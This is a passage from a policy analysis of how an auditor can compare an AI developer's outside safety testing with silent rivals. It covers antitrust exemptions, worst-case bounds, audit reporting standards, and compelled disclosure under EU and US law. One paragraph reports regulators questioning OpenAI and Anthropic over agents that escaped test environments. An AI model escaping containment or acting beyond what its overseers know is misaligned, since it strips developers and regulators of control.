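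The Frontier Model Forum's experience suggests that such caution already limits cooperation. Its director, Chris Meserole, told Congress that antitrust concerns had made members cautious about even discussing how to identify distillation, the training of a model on the outputs of a rival's model. They had not discussed how to counter it at all. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, written by people who helped develop a proposal for new legislation, quotes this testimony in support of that proposal. Meserole's account is specific enough to take seriously, although developers may also find antitrust law a convenient excuse for not sharing.

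Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* in the U.S. Senate on 23 July 2026, along with a companion bill in the House. It would exempt companies from antitrust law when they exchange information or assistance about certain serious AI risks, or agree to delay or limit a model's development or release to reduce those risks. The bill lists six kinds of risk, including help with biological or cyber weapons, theft by hostile states and the loss of human control over an AI system.

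To rely on the exemption, a company would have to prove that it acted in good faith and that no more than an insubstantial part of its conduct served another purpose. Anyone receiving information would need internal controls to limit its use for other purposes. The Attorney General could still ask a court to stop conduct that was likely to increase the risks overall. *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026), a summary from Senator Adam Schiff's office, calls for companies to notify the Department of Justice before any coordinated action, but the bill requires notice only for agreed delays and limits, so an intermediary that merely exchanged information would not have to give it.

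The bill could protect some of what D's auditor wants. Tests of whether a model helps with biological weapons concern a listed risk, and evaluating such a risk is a permitted purpose. An audit of harm to users' mental health would probably fall outside the list. D might also lose the protection if it wanted the comparison largely for its advertising. The exemption for information exchange does not cover price or cost information, so ordinary antitrust law would still apply to sharing the cost of a rival's safeguard.

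Antitrust officials from both parties have been sceptical of exemptions. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, said combining regulation with an exemption sounded like "moat-digging", meaning large companies would use it to keep out challengers. Jonathan Kanter, who led the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, argued that genuine safety cooperation needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it. The division's current head, Stanley Woodward, invited any frontier developer with a specific concern to discuss it.

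In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts asked about coordinated slowdowns also opposed an exemption but welcomed guidance. One warned against weighing safety benefits against lost competition, citing a 1978 Supreme Court case on a ban on competitive bidding by engineers. The engineers had argued that price competition would lead to unsafe work, and the court rejected this defence. The precedent is a serious obstacle for developers who want to slow down together, but it matters much less for a pool of past test counts, because the pool leaves every company free to test and release as it likes.

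It is uncertain whether Congress will pass the exemption. In September, Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety As Industry Faces Pressure* relayed a Bloomberg report, based on one unnamed source, that the exemption had become part of the annual defence bill. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the bill earlier in the year, before further negotiations. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported that congressional leaders had not released the final text as of early December.

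D's auditor does not have to wait for Congress. The companies in a pool can describe their plan to the Department of Justice and ask for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it currently intends to challenge the plan. Just Security objects that such reviews often take months, which is too slow when researchers discover an urgent vulnerability. That delay is acceptable, however, for a yearly count of outside tests.

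A favourable letter would not stop state officials or private plaintiffs from suing, although a court might find the department's reasoning persuasive. The companies could reduce their potential damages by registering the pool under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, if it qualifies as joint research. Registered ventures are generally liable only for the actual damages they cause, instead of three times that amount. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* describes the Act's protection as only partial. The protection generally excludes exchanges of cost and price information that the research does not reasonably require, which is another reason to leave such information out of the pool.

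## What an auditor can conclude when some firms refuse

E and F may stay silent even if the auditor offers them good contract terms, an intermediary and reassurance about competition law. D's auditor then has D's own figure of 80% and private replies of 60%, 70% and 90% from A, B and C, but no figures from E and F. Some conclusions hold whatever the missing figures are, and the auditor can identify them by working out the best and worst cases.

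### Best and worst cases

This method is associated with the economist Charles Manski. Molinari (2020), in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*, describes the example Manski used in 1989. Researchers want to know what share of a group of homeless people will have a home six months later, but by then they can find only some of the group. Calculating the share as if all the missing people had homes, and again as if none did, gives the highest and lowest values it could have.

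E's and F's figures could each be anything from 0% to 100%. The mean for the five comparators therefore lies between 44%, if both are 0%, and 84%, if both are 100%. The median, the middle figure, lies between 60% and 90%. D ranks second of the six companies if E and F both test less than it does, and fourth if both test more.

| Claim | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| D is the best | False | C reports 90% |
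| D is not the worst | True | A and B report less than 80% |
| D is above the comparators' average | Undecided | It fails only if E and F average 90% or more |

The range for the mean is 40 points wide because two of the five figures, or 40%, are missing. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) shows that the share of missing figures determines the width of the range for any average of outcomes with fixed limits. Asking more companies therefore doesn't narrow the range if the same share of them refuse. If an auditor asked 50 companies and 20 refused, the range would still be 40 points wide.

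The same arithmetic applies to the Future of Life Institute's 2026 survey of nine developers. Four reported independent tests before release, one reported none and four did not reply, so the true share among the nine could be from 44% to 89%. The figure of four in five is accurate only for the developers that answered.

The statistician Cochran tried worst-case ranges for surveys in 1953 but abandoned them because they were often too cautious to be useful, according to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023). The auditor can still use them to settle two of the three specific claims being checked, although a 40-point range is too wide to be a useful estimate of the average.

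The auditor needs little more evidence to settle the claim about the average. E and F can average 90% only if both test at least 80% of their releases, so evidence that either tests less is enough to confirm the claim. Suppose E's published transparency reports state that no outside evaluators tested three of its ten major releases. E's share is then at most 70%, the comparators' mean is at most 78%, and D is above average even if F tests everything.

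### Reading silence as a bad sign

Without such evidence, the auditor may resort to guessing why D refused. D may be hiding weak practices or protecting valuable methods, and the verdict on D depends on which explanation the auditor assumes.

| Assumption about E and F | Comparators' mean | Is D above it? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44% to 84% | Undecided |
| On average, they resemble the companies that replied | 73.3% | Yes |
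| Silence means weak practice, so neither exceeds A's 60% | 44% to 68% | Yes |
| Silence protects good methods, so both at least match C's 90% | 80% to 84% | No |

The replies from A, B and C fit every row equally well. Molinari points out that the data cannot refute an assumption that the missing cases resemble the observed ones. The replies also cannot show that weak companies are more likely to refuse. *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (2026) explains that when the chance of a reply depends on the answer itself, researchers generally can't work out that chance from the replies they have.

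Stronger assumptions give sharper conclusions that deserve less belief, a trade-off Manski calls the "Law of Decreasing Credibility." An auditor may report that D would be above average if neither E nor F tested more than 60% of its releases. This is correct as long as the auditor states the condition. Writing that E and F "appear to" test less would present the assumption as a finding.

Even if weak companies do refuse more often in general, there will be exceptions, and D's auditor has only two silent companies to judge.

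Finding out why a company didn't reply can help. *Using Missing Types to Improve Partial Identification* (2016) applies this idea to a study of HIV in Malawi, where some results were missing because data was collected carelessly or people had moved. The paper assumes those gaps are unrelated to infection, makes no such assumption about the other missing results, and gets a narrower range. This works less well for E. Even if its reply was lost in a spam folder, which gives the auditor no reason to suspect weak testing, one company can still be far from the average of three others.

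### When the replies may be wrong

The calculations so far treat the replies from A, B and C as correct, although they are private self-reports. If each company may have miscounted one of its ten major releases in either direction, their percentages could total anywhere from 190 to 250, and the mean for all five comparators could range from 38% to 90%.

The claim that D is not the worst still holds, because A's share is at most 70%. It is less clear that D is not the best, since C might have tested only eight of its ten releases and tied with D. The claim that D beats the average is now easier to overturn. It would be false if A, B and C each undercounted by one and E and F averaged only 75%.

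The auditor should also trust some replies more than others. A and B reported figures below D's, and a company has little reason to make itself look worse than it is. C's 90% is flattering and unchecked, yet it is the only evidence that D is not the best. An auditor with time for only one more check should therefore ask C for its test reports.

The auditor has to choose the allowance for error, and one release in ten is only an example. It could base the allowance on how far D's form differed from D's records, or on the corrections companies made to their entries. With so few companies, either method would give only a rough estimate. The auditor should publish the allowance unless that would help readers work out a company's figure.

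### How financial auditors report missing evidence

Financial auditors often have to report on a company without all the evidence they wanted. *International Standard on Auditing 705 (Revised)* (ISA 705), from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), calls an inability to obtain enough suitable evidence a limitation on the scope of the audit. Failing to get evidence one way doesn't count as a limitation if the auditor can get enough suitable evidence another way, as D's auditor did with E's transparency reports.

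If a limitation remains, the auditor considers what errors it might conceal. If those errors could be material (large enough to affect readers' decisions) but not pervasive, the auditor gives a qualified opinion, which approves the accounts "except for the possible effects" of the gap. If they could be both material and pervasive, the auditor issues a disclaimer, stating that it expresses no opinion. Effects are pervasive if they spread beyond particular items, could represent a substantial proportion of the accounts, or are fundamental to readers' understanding of a disclosure. *ISA (Ireland) 705 (Revised May 2026)* (2026), issued by Ireland's audit regulator, IAASA, keeps this definition.

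Two of the model reports in ISA 705 resemble the problem with E and F, because the missing evidence belongs to another company. In one, the client owns a stake in a foreign business, and the auditor qualifies its opinion because it cannot access that business's financial information, managers or auditors. In the other, the auditor disclaims an opinion because it cannot access the managers or auditors of a joint venture that makes up over 90% of the client's net assets.

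ISA 705 also distinguishes limitations that management imposes from those beyond the client's control, such as the silence of E and F. If D had instead forbidden its auditor to contact E, the auditor would have to ask D to lift the ban and, if D refused, raise the matter with those who oversee D's management. If the resulting gap was serious enough to require a disclaimer, the auditor would have to withdraw where that was practicable and legal.

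Under a separate standard, IAASB's *Assurance Engagements Other than Audits or Reviews of Historical Financial Information* (ISAE 3000), the auditor can also give separate conclusions on different aspects of a subject. For D's three claims, the auditor could reject "D is the best", accept "D is not the worst" and disclaim a conclusion on the claim about the average, since the missing figures could reverse it. A single conclusion on a long report about D's testing might instead need only a qualification, because the comparison would be a small part of the report. IAASB's *ISSA 5000 Sustainability Assurance Illustrative Reports* (2025) extend this approach to sustainability reports, with examples of both a qualified conclusion and a disclaimer.

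ISAE 3000 allows an auditor to treat a refusal as evidence in some cases, such as when a party to the engagement refuses to provide a written statement the auditor has requested. If D refused to confirm in writing that it had handed over all the relevant records, the auditor would have good reason to worry. E and F are not parties to D's audit and never agreed to cooperate, so their refusals are much weaker evidence.

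The standard is also stricter about self-reports than D's auditor has been so far. It does not treat written statements from the parties to an engagement as sufficient evidence on their own. An auditor who applied the same rule to A, B and C would have to check their figures or qualify even the conclusion that D is not the worst. An AI auditor can borrow these forms of conclusion without meeting the full standard, but should not claim to have worked "by reference to" ISAE 3000, because the IAASB warns that such wording may mislead readers.

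### A sample paragraph

The report has to explain the gap without giving away the confidential replies, which rules out publishing the ranges. Like a pooled average, they would expose the replies: five times the lowest possible mean, 44%, is the three replies' total of 220, and the ends of the median's range are A's and C's actual figures. Even the statement that the claim fails if E and F average 90% would let a reader work back to 220. The auditor should keep these calculations in its private file and publish something like this:

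> D claims that the share of its major releases tested by outside organisations before launch is above its competitors' average. The auditor checked D's share, 80%, against D's records for October 2025 to September 2026. It asked five competitors for the same figure, and D placed no limits on whom it could contact. Three replied in confidence, and the auditor did not check their replies against original records. Two did not reply after a reminder, and the auditor found no other evidence that settled the question. At least one competitor reported a higher share than D and at least one reported a lower share, so on that evidence D's share is neither the highest nor the lowest of the six. The missing figures could place the competitors' average above or below D's share, so the auditor draws no conclusion about whether D is above average. It also draws no conclusion about the practices of the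 two companies that did not reply.

The paragraph doesn't name E and F. If readers know which five companies the auditor approached, naming the two that refused also identifies the three that replied. The auditor can name E and F if its first letter warned all five companies that it might name those that refused, and if the three that replied agree.

Some information still leaks, because a reader who knows the method can infer from the lack of a conclusion that the three replies average at least two-thirds. If they averaged less, D would be above average even if E and F tested everything. A, B and C should see the wording before publication. The contract should also require D to quote the two paragraphs in full, or D could advertise only that an auditor had found it "not the worst".

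### When missing data is worth demanding

The auditor should demand missing data only if it could change a conclusion that matters. The ranges show whether it could. On the reported figures, D is neither the best nor the worst firm, whatever E and F might disclose, so the auditor has no reason to press E and F for data to establish that.

E's and F's figures could change the verdict on the average, but that verdict may not matter. If D only wants the claim for an advertisement, it can drop the claim, and nobody needs to press E or F for their figures. The case for pressing them is stronger if someone will act on the verdict. For example, D's policy might let it cut back on outside testing only while it does more than its competitors on average. A wrong verdict could then lead D to cut back on testing that would have found a dangerous flaw.

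Even then, D may be able to make a safe decision without E's and F's figures. Manski recommends a rule called minimax regret for decisions like this. For each option, the decision-maker works out how much worse it could turn out than the best choice, then picks the option for which that gap is smallest. If wrongly cutting back on testing would mean a loss of 100 and wrongly continuing would mean a loss of 10, D should continue and accept the possible loss of 10.

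Data is most needed when its absence makes a company less cautious. For example, if a rival withholds data, Anthropic's duty to delay when it leads can lapse. An auditor can't correct this by assuming the worst about the rival, because the policy requires evidence. Data on the capabilities of rivals' unreleased models is therefore much more worth pursuing than E's count of outside tests, because its absence could affect whether Anthropic delays a dangerous model.

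The auditor should ask a company for the least information that would settle the question before pressing it for everything. E might refuse to give its exact share but agree to say whether it is below 80%. If it is, D is above average on the reported figures, and the auditor doesn't need F's figure. If E's share is 80% or more, the answer still depends on F's figure, and the auditor has a specific reason to ask F again.

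## Compelled disclosure as a last resort

An AI developer's auditor cannot force a competing firm to disclose data, because a private auditor's rights come from contracts and the competitor hasn't signed one. Only a regulator, legislature or court can compel disclosure, by demanding information under legal penalty. If the competitor won't share a figure that could change an important conclusion, the auditor can ask one of these bodies to act, but the body decides what to demand and who may read the reply.

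The table sets out the main routes in the European Union and the United States.

| Route | Who can demand what | How a developer can resist | What D's auditor may see |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU information request (AI Act, Article 91) | The European Commission can ask a developer for what it needs to check that developer's compliance | Argue that the Act does not apply or that the request goes too far, and contest any fine in the EU's courts | Nothing, unless the developer agrees |
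| EU evaluation (Article 92) | The Commission's AI Office can test a model and request access to it, including source code | The same arguments | Nothing, unless the developer agrees |
| Section 6(b) order | The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can require companies to report on their business and practices | Negotiate, petition the FTC to limit or cancel the order, then fight enforcement in court | Totals or findings the FTC publishes |
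| Civil investigative demand | The FTC can require documents, answers and testimony about a suspected violation | The same steps | Whatever comes out in a settlement or lawsuit |
| Congressional subpoena | A committee can demand documents and testimony for a legislative purpose | Negotiate, or refuse and risk contempt proceedings | Whatever the committee publishes |
| Court subpoena | A party to a lawsuit can demand relevant evidence, even from companies outside the case | Ask the judge to cancel or narrow it, or to order secrecy | The evidence itself, but only as an expert working on that case |
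| Mandatory audit (Illinois, from 2028) | The developer's own auditor can see whatever the audit reasonably requires | Impose security rules on the auditor and redact the published report | The redacted report |

### The European Commission's powers

Under *Article 91* of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can ask a developer of general-purpose models for the documents the Act requires it to keep, and for any other information needed to check its compliance. The request has to state its purpose and deadline, and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. These fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

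Some of what D's auditor wants may already be on file. Under Measure 10.1 of the EU Code of Practice, signatories keep detailed descriptions of each model's architecture, evaluations and safeguards for at least ten years after release, and the AI Office can request them. The public gets only the summaries described earlier.

The European Commission's *Article 92* lets the AI Office evaluate a model if the developer's answers to a request are insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks. The Commission may appoint experts to do the evaluation, but they have to be independent of every AI developer, so an auditor paid by D would probably not qualify. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes the office's powers as designed to escalate. After requests and evaluations, the Commission can require a developer to add safeguards or withdraw a model from the market.

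Article 78 of the Act requires the Commission and its experts to protect trade secrets and confidential business information, with no exception for a competitor's auditor. But it does not stop a company from sharing its own answers, so D's auditor could ask C for a copy of what it told the Commission about outside testing. Providing the copy would take C little extra work. It would still count as a private self-report, but a better one than most, because C would have risked a fine by giving the Commission false figures.

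The Commission first used these powers in late August 2026, about three weeks after they took effect. Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) reported that the Commission sent requests to more than 30 companies. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests and attributes the 30 companies to the set on copyright and training data, so the figure doesn't show how many companies were asked about safety. The other set covered security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of released models, and the Commission has not said who received it.

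ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the Commission had asked the largest companies how they used outside experts to test their models. D's auditor asked E and F a similar question. If the Commission used the same wording for every company, it may now have the comparison the auditor wants, but it cannot share that comparison with the auditor.

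It is unclear whether the companies had to answer. Mätzler notes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the letters were titled "Simple request for information". In EU competition cases, a company may ignore a simple request, though the Commission can fine it for a misleading reply. Only a request made by formal decision obliges it to respond. Mondaq describes the same distinction for some AI systems but calls requests to model developers legally binding. Article 91 also states that the developer "shall supply the information requested", so a company that ignored the letters would probably have had a weak case. Virkkunen told ECO that the companies did reply.

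On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about incidents in which their agents had escaped test environments. It asked how many there had been, which models were involved and which had happened in Europe. The Act already requires companies to report serious incidents, and both had done so. Even so, Virkkunen said the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. This limits compelled disclosure, which can only obtain information the companies have recorded.

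OpenAI and Anthropic may also argue that the Act does not cover these incidents, because it generally exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market. Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* reports that specialists think the Act does not apply for this reason. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official who agreed that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but said they would apply once a model escaped and affected the EU market.

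This dispute matters more to Anthropic's auditor than to D's. Anthropic's duty to delay when it leads depends on rivals' unreleased models, and it is doubtful that the Commission can ask about a model that has stayed inside its test environment. Article 91 also lets the Commission ask Google for information to check whether Google complies with the Act, but not merely to find out whether Anthropic is keeping a voluntary promise.

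### What the FTC can demand

American law gives the FTC broader powers, although its current investigation of AI developers is poorly suited to comparing them. *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (Infobae, 2026) reports that a senior official told Reuters on 30 September 2026 that the agency was investigating the whole industry, including Anthropic, OpenAI and METR. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reports that the agency sent civil investigative demands to Anthropic and OpenAI on 14 October. Each demand was more than 50 pages long and sought documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy.

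An FTC spokesperson confirmed that the agency's demands to Anthropic and OpenAI concerned possible consumer protection violations (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). On 26 October the agency also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). In early November, Infobae reported that the FTC had taken no legal action against either company.

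Such investigators look for evidence that a particular company misled or harmed consumers. They do not need to count outside tests the same way at every developer, and no public account suggests that they have tried.

The investigation does show that an auditor can itself face demands for information. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) names an evaluator alongside two developers, and Curi's source expected demands to outside AI organisations to follow. If D's auditor held C's test reports, the FTC could demand them from the auditor. C's lawyers will have noticed this, which gives the auditor another reason to keep few documents and to promise C notice of any demand.

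The FTC could also take an interest if D itself advertised that it tests a larger share of its releases than its competitors do on average. The FTC expects advertisers to have a reasonable basis for such claims before they make them. It could demand figures from E and F to show that the claim was false, but it would be simpler to ask D for its evidence. D has no data on E or F, so the FTC could deal with the claim without compelling either firm to disclose anything.

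Section 6(b) of the FTC Act is much better suited to comparing companies. It lets the agency order them to answer written questions about their "organization, business, conduct, practices, management", even if it doesn't suspect anyone of breaking the law. In January 2024 the FTC used it to question Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI about AI investments and partnerships. The companies had 45 days to respond, and FTC staff published a report on the answers about a year after the orders.

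National Law Review's *FTC Launches Personalized Pricing and Compensation 6(b) Study* describes a more recent set of orders, which the agency sent to nine companies on 28 October 2026 to learn how they use personal data to set prices and pay. Recipients again have 45 days to respond, and must discuss the order with FTC staff within 14. An agency generally needs clearance from the White House budget office to put identical questions to ten or more companies. The AI Safety Index also covers nine developers, so the FTC could question a similar group without that clearance.

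When the FTC announced the pricing study, it complained that an earlier one, under the previous administration, had questioned only consultancies and learned nothing about actual pricing decisions. The complaint is partly political, but its practical point applies to AI. An order to METR would produce what METR had seen of OpenAI, but not the information that only OpenAI has.

### The Line of Business programme

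The FTC used section 6(b) in the 1970s to solve a problem much like the one D's auditor faces. Large manufacturers published their finances, but each divided its business into different categories, so nobody could compare firms' profits in, say, one type of machinery. The agency wanted every company to report revenues, costs, profits and assets under the same market categories. When officials reviewed the first form in 1974, they found that no other federal source had the information, according to a federal trial court's ruling in *Aluminum Company of America v. FTC* (S.D.N.Y. 1975).

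*Appeal of FTC Line of Business Report Litigation* (1978), a decision by the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., describes how the programme developed. The FTC began designing the form in 1970 and tested it by collecting 1973 data from a limited group of companies. It then revised the form, published a draft, heard 20 witnesses and considered nearly 100 comments. In August 1975 it ordered about 450 of the country's largest manufacturers to report their 1974 figures.

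Of these, 180 asked the FTC to cancel the orders. A companion survey of about 1,100 companies led to 390 such requests. The agency dropped one question that would have made each company in the companion survey rank itself in every product category, but otherwise refused the requests. It then went to court against the companies that still would not answer.

The companies lost. The appeals court held that a court must enforce such an order if the agency has the power to ask, the request is relevant and reasonably definite, and answering it would not be unduly burdensome. A company that claims an undue burden must prove it. The trial judge had invited the companies to submit their best cost evidence and found that even their highest estimates were trivial compared with their operating budgets. The appeals court also relied on an earlier Supreme Court ruling that the agency may question the companies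 best placed to answer, even though they have the strongest reasons to refuse.

One of the companies' main worries was that readers might work out a single company's figures from the published totals, as A could with a pool of three. The court called this premature, because the FTC's own rules allowed the agency to use the data only for statistical reports that did not identify any company. Companies could also explain in advance why their figures would be especially easy to pick out.

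The programme worked as a source of comparable data. Economists studied individual companies' figures inside the FTC, and officials checked that their papers didn't identify any company. An AI regulator could let auditors work on the same terms, as long as they left with only an agreed result. For example, D's auditor might be allowed to learn only whether E's share was below 80%.

But the programme was slow. The appeals court ruled almost three years after the FTC sent the orders, and the agency didn't publish the 1974 statistics until 1981. The FTC was still renewing permission for the form in April 1979, when GAO's *Views on the Benefits of the Federal Trade Commission's Line-of-Business Form* (1979) recorded the fourth approval, but it collected no data covering years after 1977. Old profit figures still interest economists, but an auditor would have little use for a seven-year-old count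 of tests on obsolete AI models. A new order might move faster because the 1978 ruling settled several of the arguments, although a determined company could find others.

### Congress and the courts

A congressional committee can act more quickly than the FTC if its members want to. It can subpoena documents and executives for any legitimate legislative purpose, and considering an AI law would easily qualify. It would rarely produce careful counts, because members choose their own questions and striking answers get more attention at a hearing. A company can negotiate over a subpoena for months, and Congress often struggles to enforce one against someone who refuses to comply.

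Confidentiality is weaker here than on any other route, because a congressional committee can publish a trade secret and the company has little legal remedy. Documents given to the FTC may also reach a committee. In the 1980 case *Federal Trade Commission v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas Corporation*, the agency had offered companies a procedure to protect their documents, but it exempted official requests from courts and Congress, for which it promised ten days' notice only "where possible".

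A court subpoena requires a lawsuit, and D's auditor cannot start one just because E ignored its form. If a competitor sued D for false advertising over its testing claim, D could subpoena E and F for their figures even though neither was part of the case. E and F could ask the judge for a protective order, which often limits access to outside lawyers and named experts. An auditor hired as an expert might read E's records under that order but could not use them to finish D's audit.

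Courts have long dealt with companies that want their rivals' data to defend themselves. In the D.C. Circuit's *Fed. Trade Comm'n v. Crowther* (1970), the FTC had challenged a cement company's purchase of several concrete firms. At the company's request, the agency subpoenaed confidential information from the company's actual and potential competitors, who did not object to all disclosure. The request they disputed came from the cement company's lawyers rather than a private auditor, and the agency issued the subpoenas only because it already had a case in progress.

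AI developers now face lawsuits that could force them to disclose safety records. Curi reported that a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October, accusing it of misleading users about the safety of its chatbot. OpenAI may have to give those states a lot of evidence, some of which may become public at trial. An auditor of another developer can read whatever becomes public but has no say in what the states request.

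### Requiring every developer to have an audit

Legislators could require every developer to hire an auditor, which would avoid the need to pursue refusals one by one. Illinois has done this for the largest developers through SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which its governor signed on 6 July 2026. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and the audit requirement a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* points out that California's and New York's laws have no such requirement.

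The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires an annual audit by a competent third party. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The developer must give the auditor unredacted versions of everything it publishes under the Act and any other material the auditor reasonably needs, but it may require the auditor to read sensitive records on site and forbid copying. An auditor should check these terms against the signed version.

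Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The report must assess the developer's internal controls, describe any material departure from the Act's requirements, and explain the auditor's methods. If E and F are large developers, both must publish such reports from 2028, whether or not they answer D's auditor.

These reports may still be hard to compare because the audits, according to the law firm Akerman, determine whether developers follow their own stated protocols, and those protocols differ. Suppose D promises outside tests of all ten of its major releases but completes eight, while E promises them for only its four most capable models and completes all four. Only D's auditor would report a departure, although D had twice as many releases tested.

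Legislators could fix much of this by adding a one-page schedule of counts to every audit, with the same definitions for each company. The schedule could include the number of major releases, the number that outsiders tested before launch, and the working days each test took. Each developer's auditor would check the figures against original records, so they would qualify as third-party attestations. The schedule would cost far less than a special order to every company, and developers would know in advance what to record. But they would also know which figures to improve for show, so the schedule would need occasional changes and an open-ended question.

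Even with that addition, the Act would miss some developers because the audit duty has the same revenue threshold as California's law. A company with few customers could avoid audits however capable its models were. Foreign companies are not exempt, at least on paper. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes that the Illinois, California and New York laws reach any developer whose models are accessible to users in those states.

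One clause of the Act may help auditors even before the first audits. It forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. The clause is not limited to public statements, so a false reply to D's auditor might break the law. The auditor could mention the clause in its letter, but that might lead a nervous company to say nothing.

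### When compulsion is worth the trouble

The best argument for compulsion is that voluntary requests tend to fail with the companies an auditor most needs to hear from, since a developer with weak safeguards has little reason to answer. A legal order requires companies to answer, and it can also set one definition for all of them, so the auditor does not have to argue about whether paid testers count.

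Compulsion solves the free-riding problem too, because a company that answers no longer takes on a burden that its rivals can avoid by staying silent. It also reduces the difficulty with competition law, because developers that each answer a regulator aren't making an agreement with each other. The regulator still has to be careful about what it publishes.

However, companies answer a legal demand differently from a voluntary request. In its survey answer about outside testers, for example, Google DeepMind explained how it pays them. A lawyer replying to a regulator that could fine the company might have written only "yes". The regulator would get a more reliable answer to its exact question but might learn less about anything it had failed to ask.

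Developers may also become more careful about what they write down and whom they let in. METR's work at OpenAI and Anthropic relied on their cooperation, and the FTC then included METR in its investigation. A company considering an outside evaluator may now wonder whether it is creating a second set of records for investigators to demand. This is a real drawback, but it would be unwise to rule out compulsion because of it, since a developer could then keep regulators away from its records just by threatening to stop cooperating.

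American developers could also claim that a disclosure law violates their freedom of speech. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court found that California had probably violated free speech protections by requiring social media companies to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and misinformation. A rule that made developers publish their opinions about catastrophic risk might meet the same objection. A rule requiring a confidential count of tests would be much easier to defend, because the count is a fact about the business and the company would not have to publish it. Akerman likens the Illinois Act to securities law because the Act does not, on its face, let the state declare which models are good or bad.

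Foreign developers are the hardest to reach. The Commission's August requests also went to Chinese companies, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). The AI Act covers any company that places a model on the EU market, but a developer with no European offices or assets may ignore a fine. Chinese law also forbids companies from giving data stored in China to foreign law enforcement bodies without official approval, so DeepSeek or Alibaba might be unable to answer fully even if willing. If only Western firms complied, the comparison would omit several of the developers outsiders know least about.

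On balance, a standing duty to report a few audited counts seems better than repeated special demands. Special demands make sense for facts that could change a decision about serious harm and that no routine report would contain, such as whether an unreleased model has crossed a dangerous threshold.

### From public evidence to an official demand

An auditor should take the least intrusive step that could settle the question, and stop once the question is settled or no longer matters.

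| Step | Condition for taking it |
|---|---|
| Search public documents and test released models | The audit includes a comparative claim |
| Send every comparator the same voluntary form | Public evidence leaves the claim undecided |
| Ask a narrower question, or offer stricter secrecy or an intermediary | A company has refused, and its answer could still change the conclusion |
| Ask for a copy of what the company has already given a regulator or its own auditor | The company has probably had to prepare such a document |
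| Report the gap and draw no conclusion | The audited developer can act safely without the answer |
| Describe the gap to a public authority | The developer cannot act safely without the answer, and the authority has its own legal reason to ask |
| The authority sends a narrow demand to every relevant developer | It has no easier way to get the information |
| The authority inspects records or tests the model | The answers are incomplete or look wrong |

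D's claim about outside testing would normally stop at the fifth step, because D can drop the claim and keep testing.

The auditor's contract with D should allow it to approach a regulator about missing data, and its letter to a comparator should mention that it might do so. The auditor must not include C's confidential figures in the referral unless C has agreed or the law requires it. It also should not use the threat of a referral to bargain for answers, because a company that feels blackmailed will probably send the next letter to its lawyers.

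The authority could limit its demand to one question for each developer: "Has any model you have trained, released or not, met the threshold defined below, and when did you reach that conclusion?" It could then tell an auditor of Anthropic only whether at least one rival had answered yes. That would largely show whether Anthropic has the lead that its duty to delay depends on, without revealing which rival had met the threshold or how.

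Even this would reveal some information about rivals. If the auditor reported that Anthropic had a duty to delay, Anthropic and its investors could infer that no rival was close. If a rival had answered yes, Anthropic might drop its delay. The authority would have to decide whether an accurate answer was worth those effects. A company that expected to be asked every year would also have time to argue about how the threshold was defined.

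The order in the table applies only when there is time to follow it. An auditor who finds evidence that a rival's model is about to cause serious harm should take legal advice and contact the relevant authority at once, without waiting six weeks for a reply to a questionnaire.
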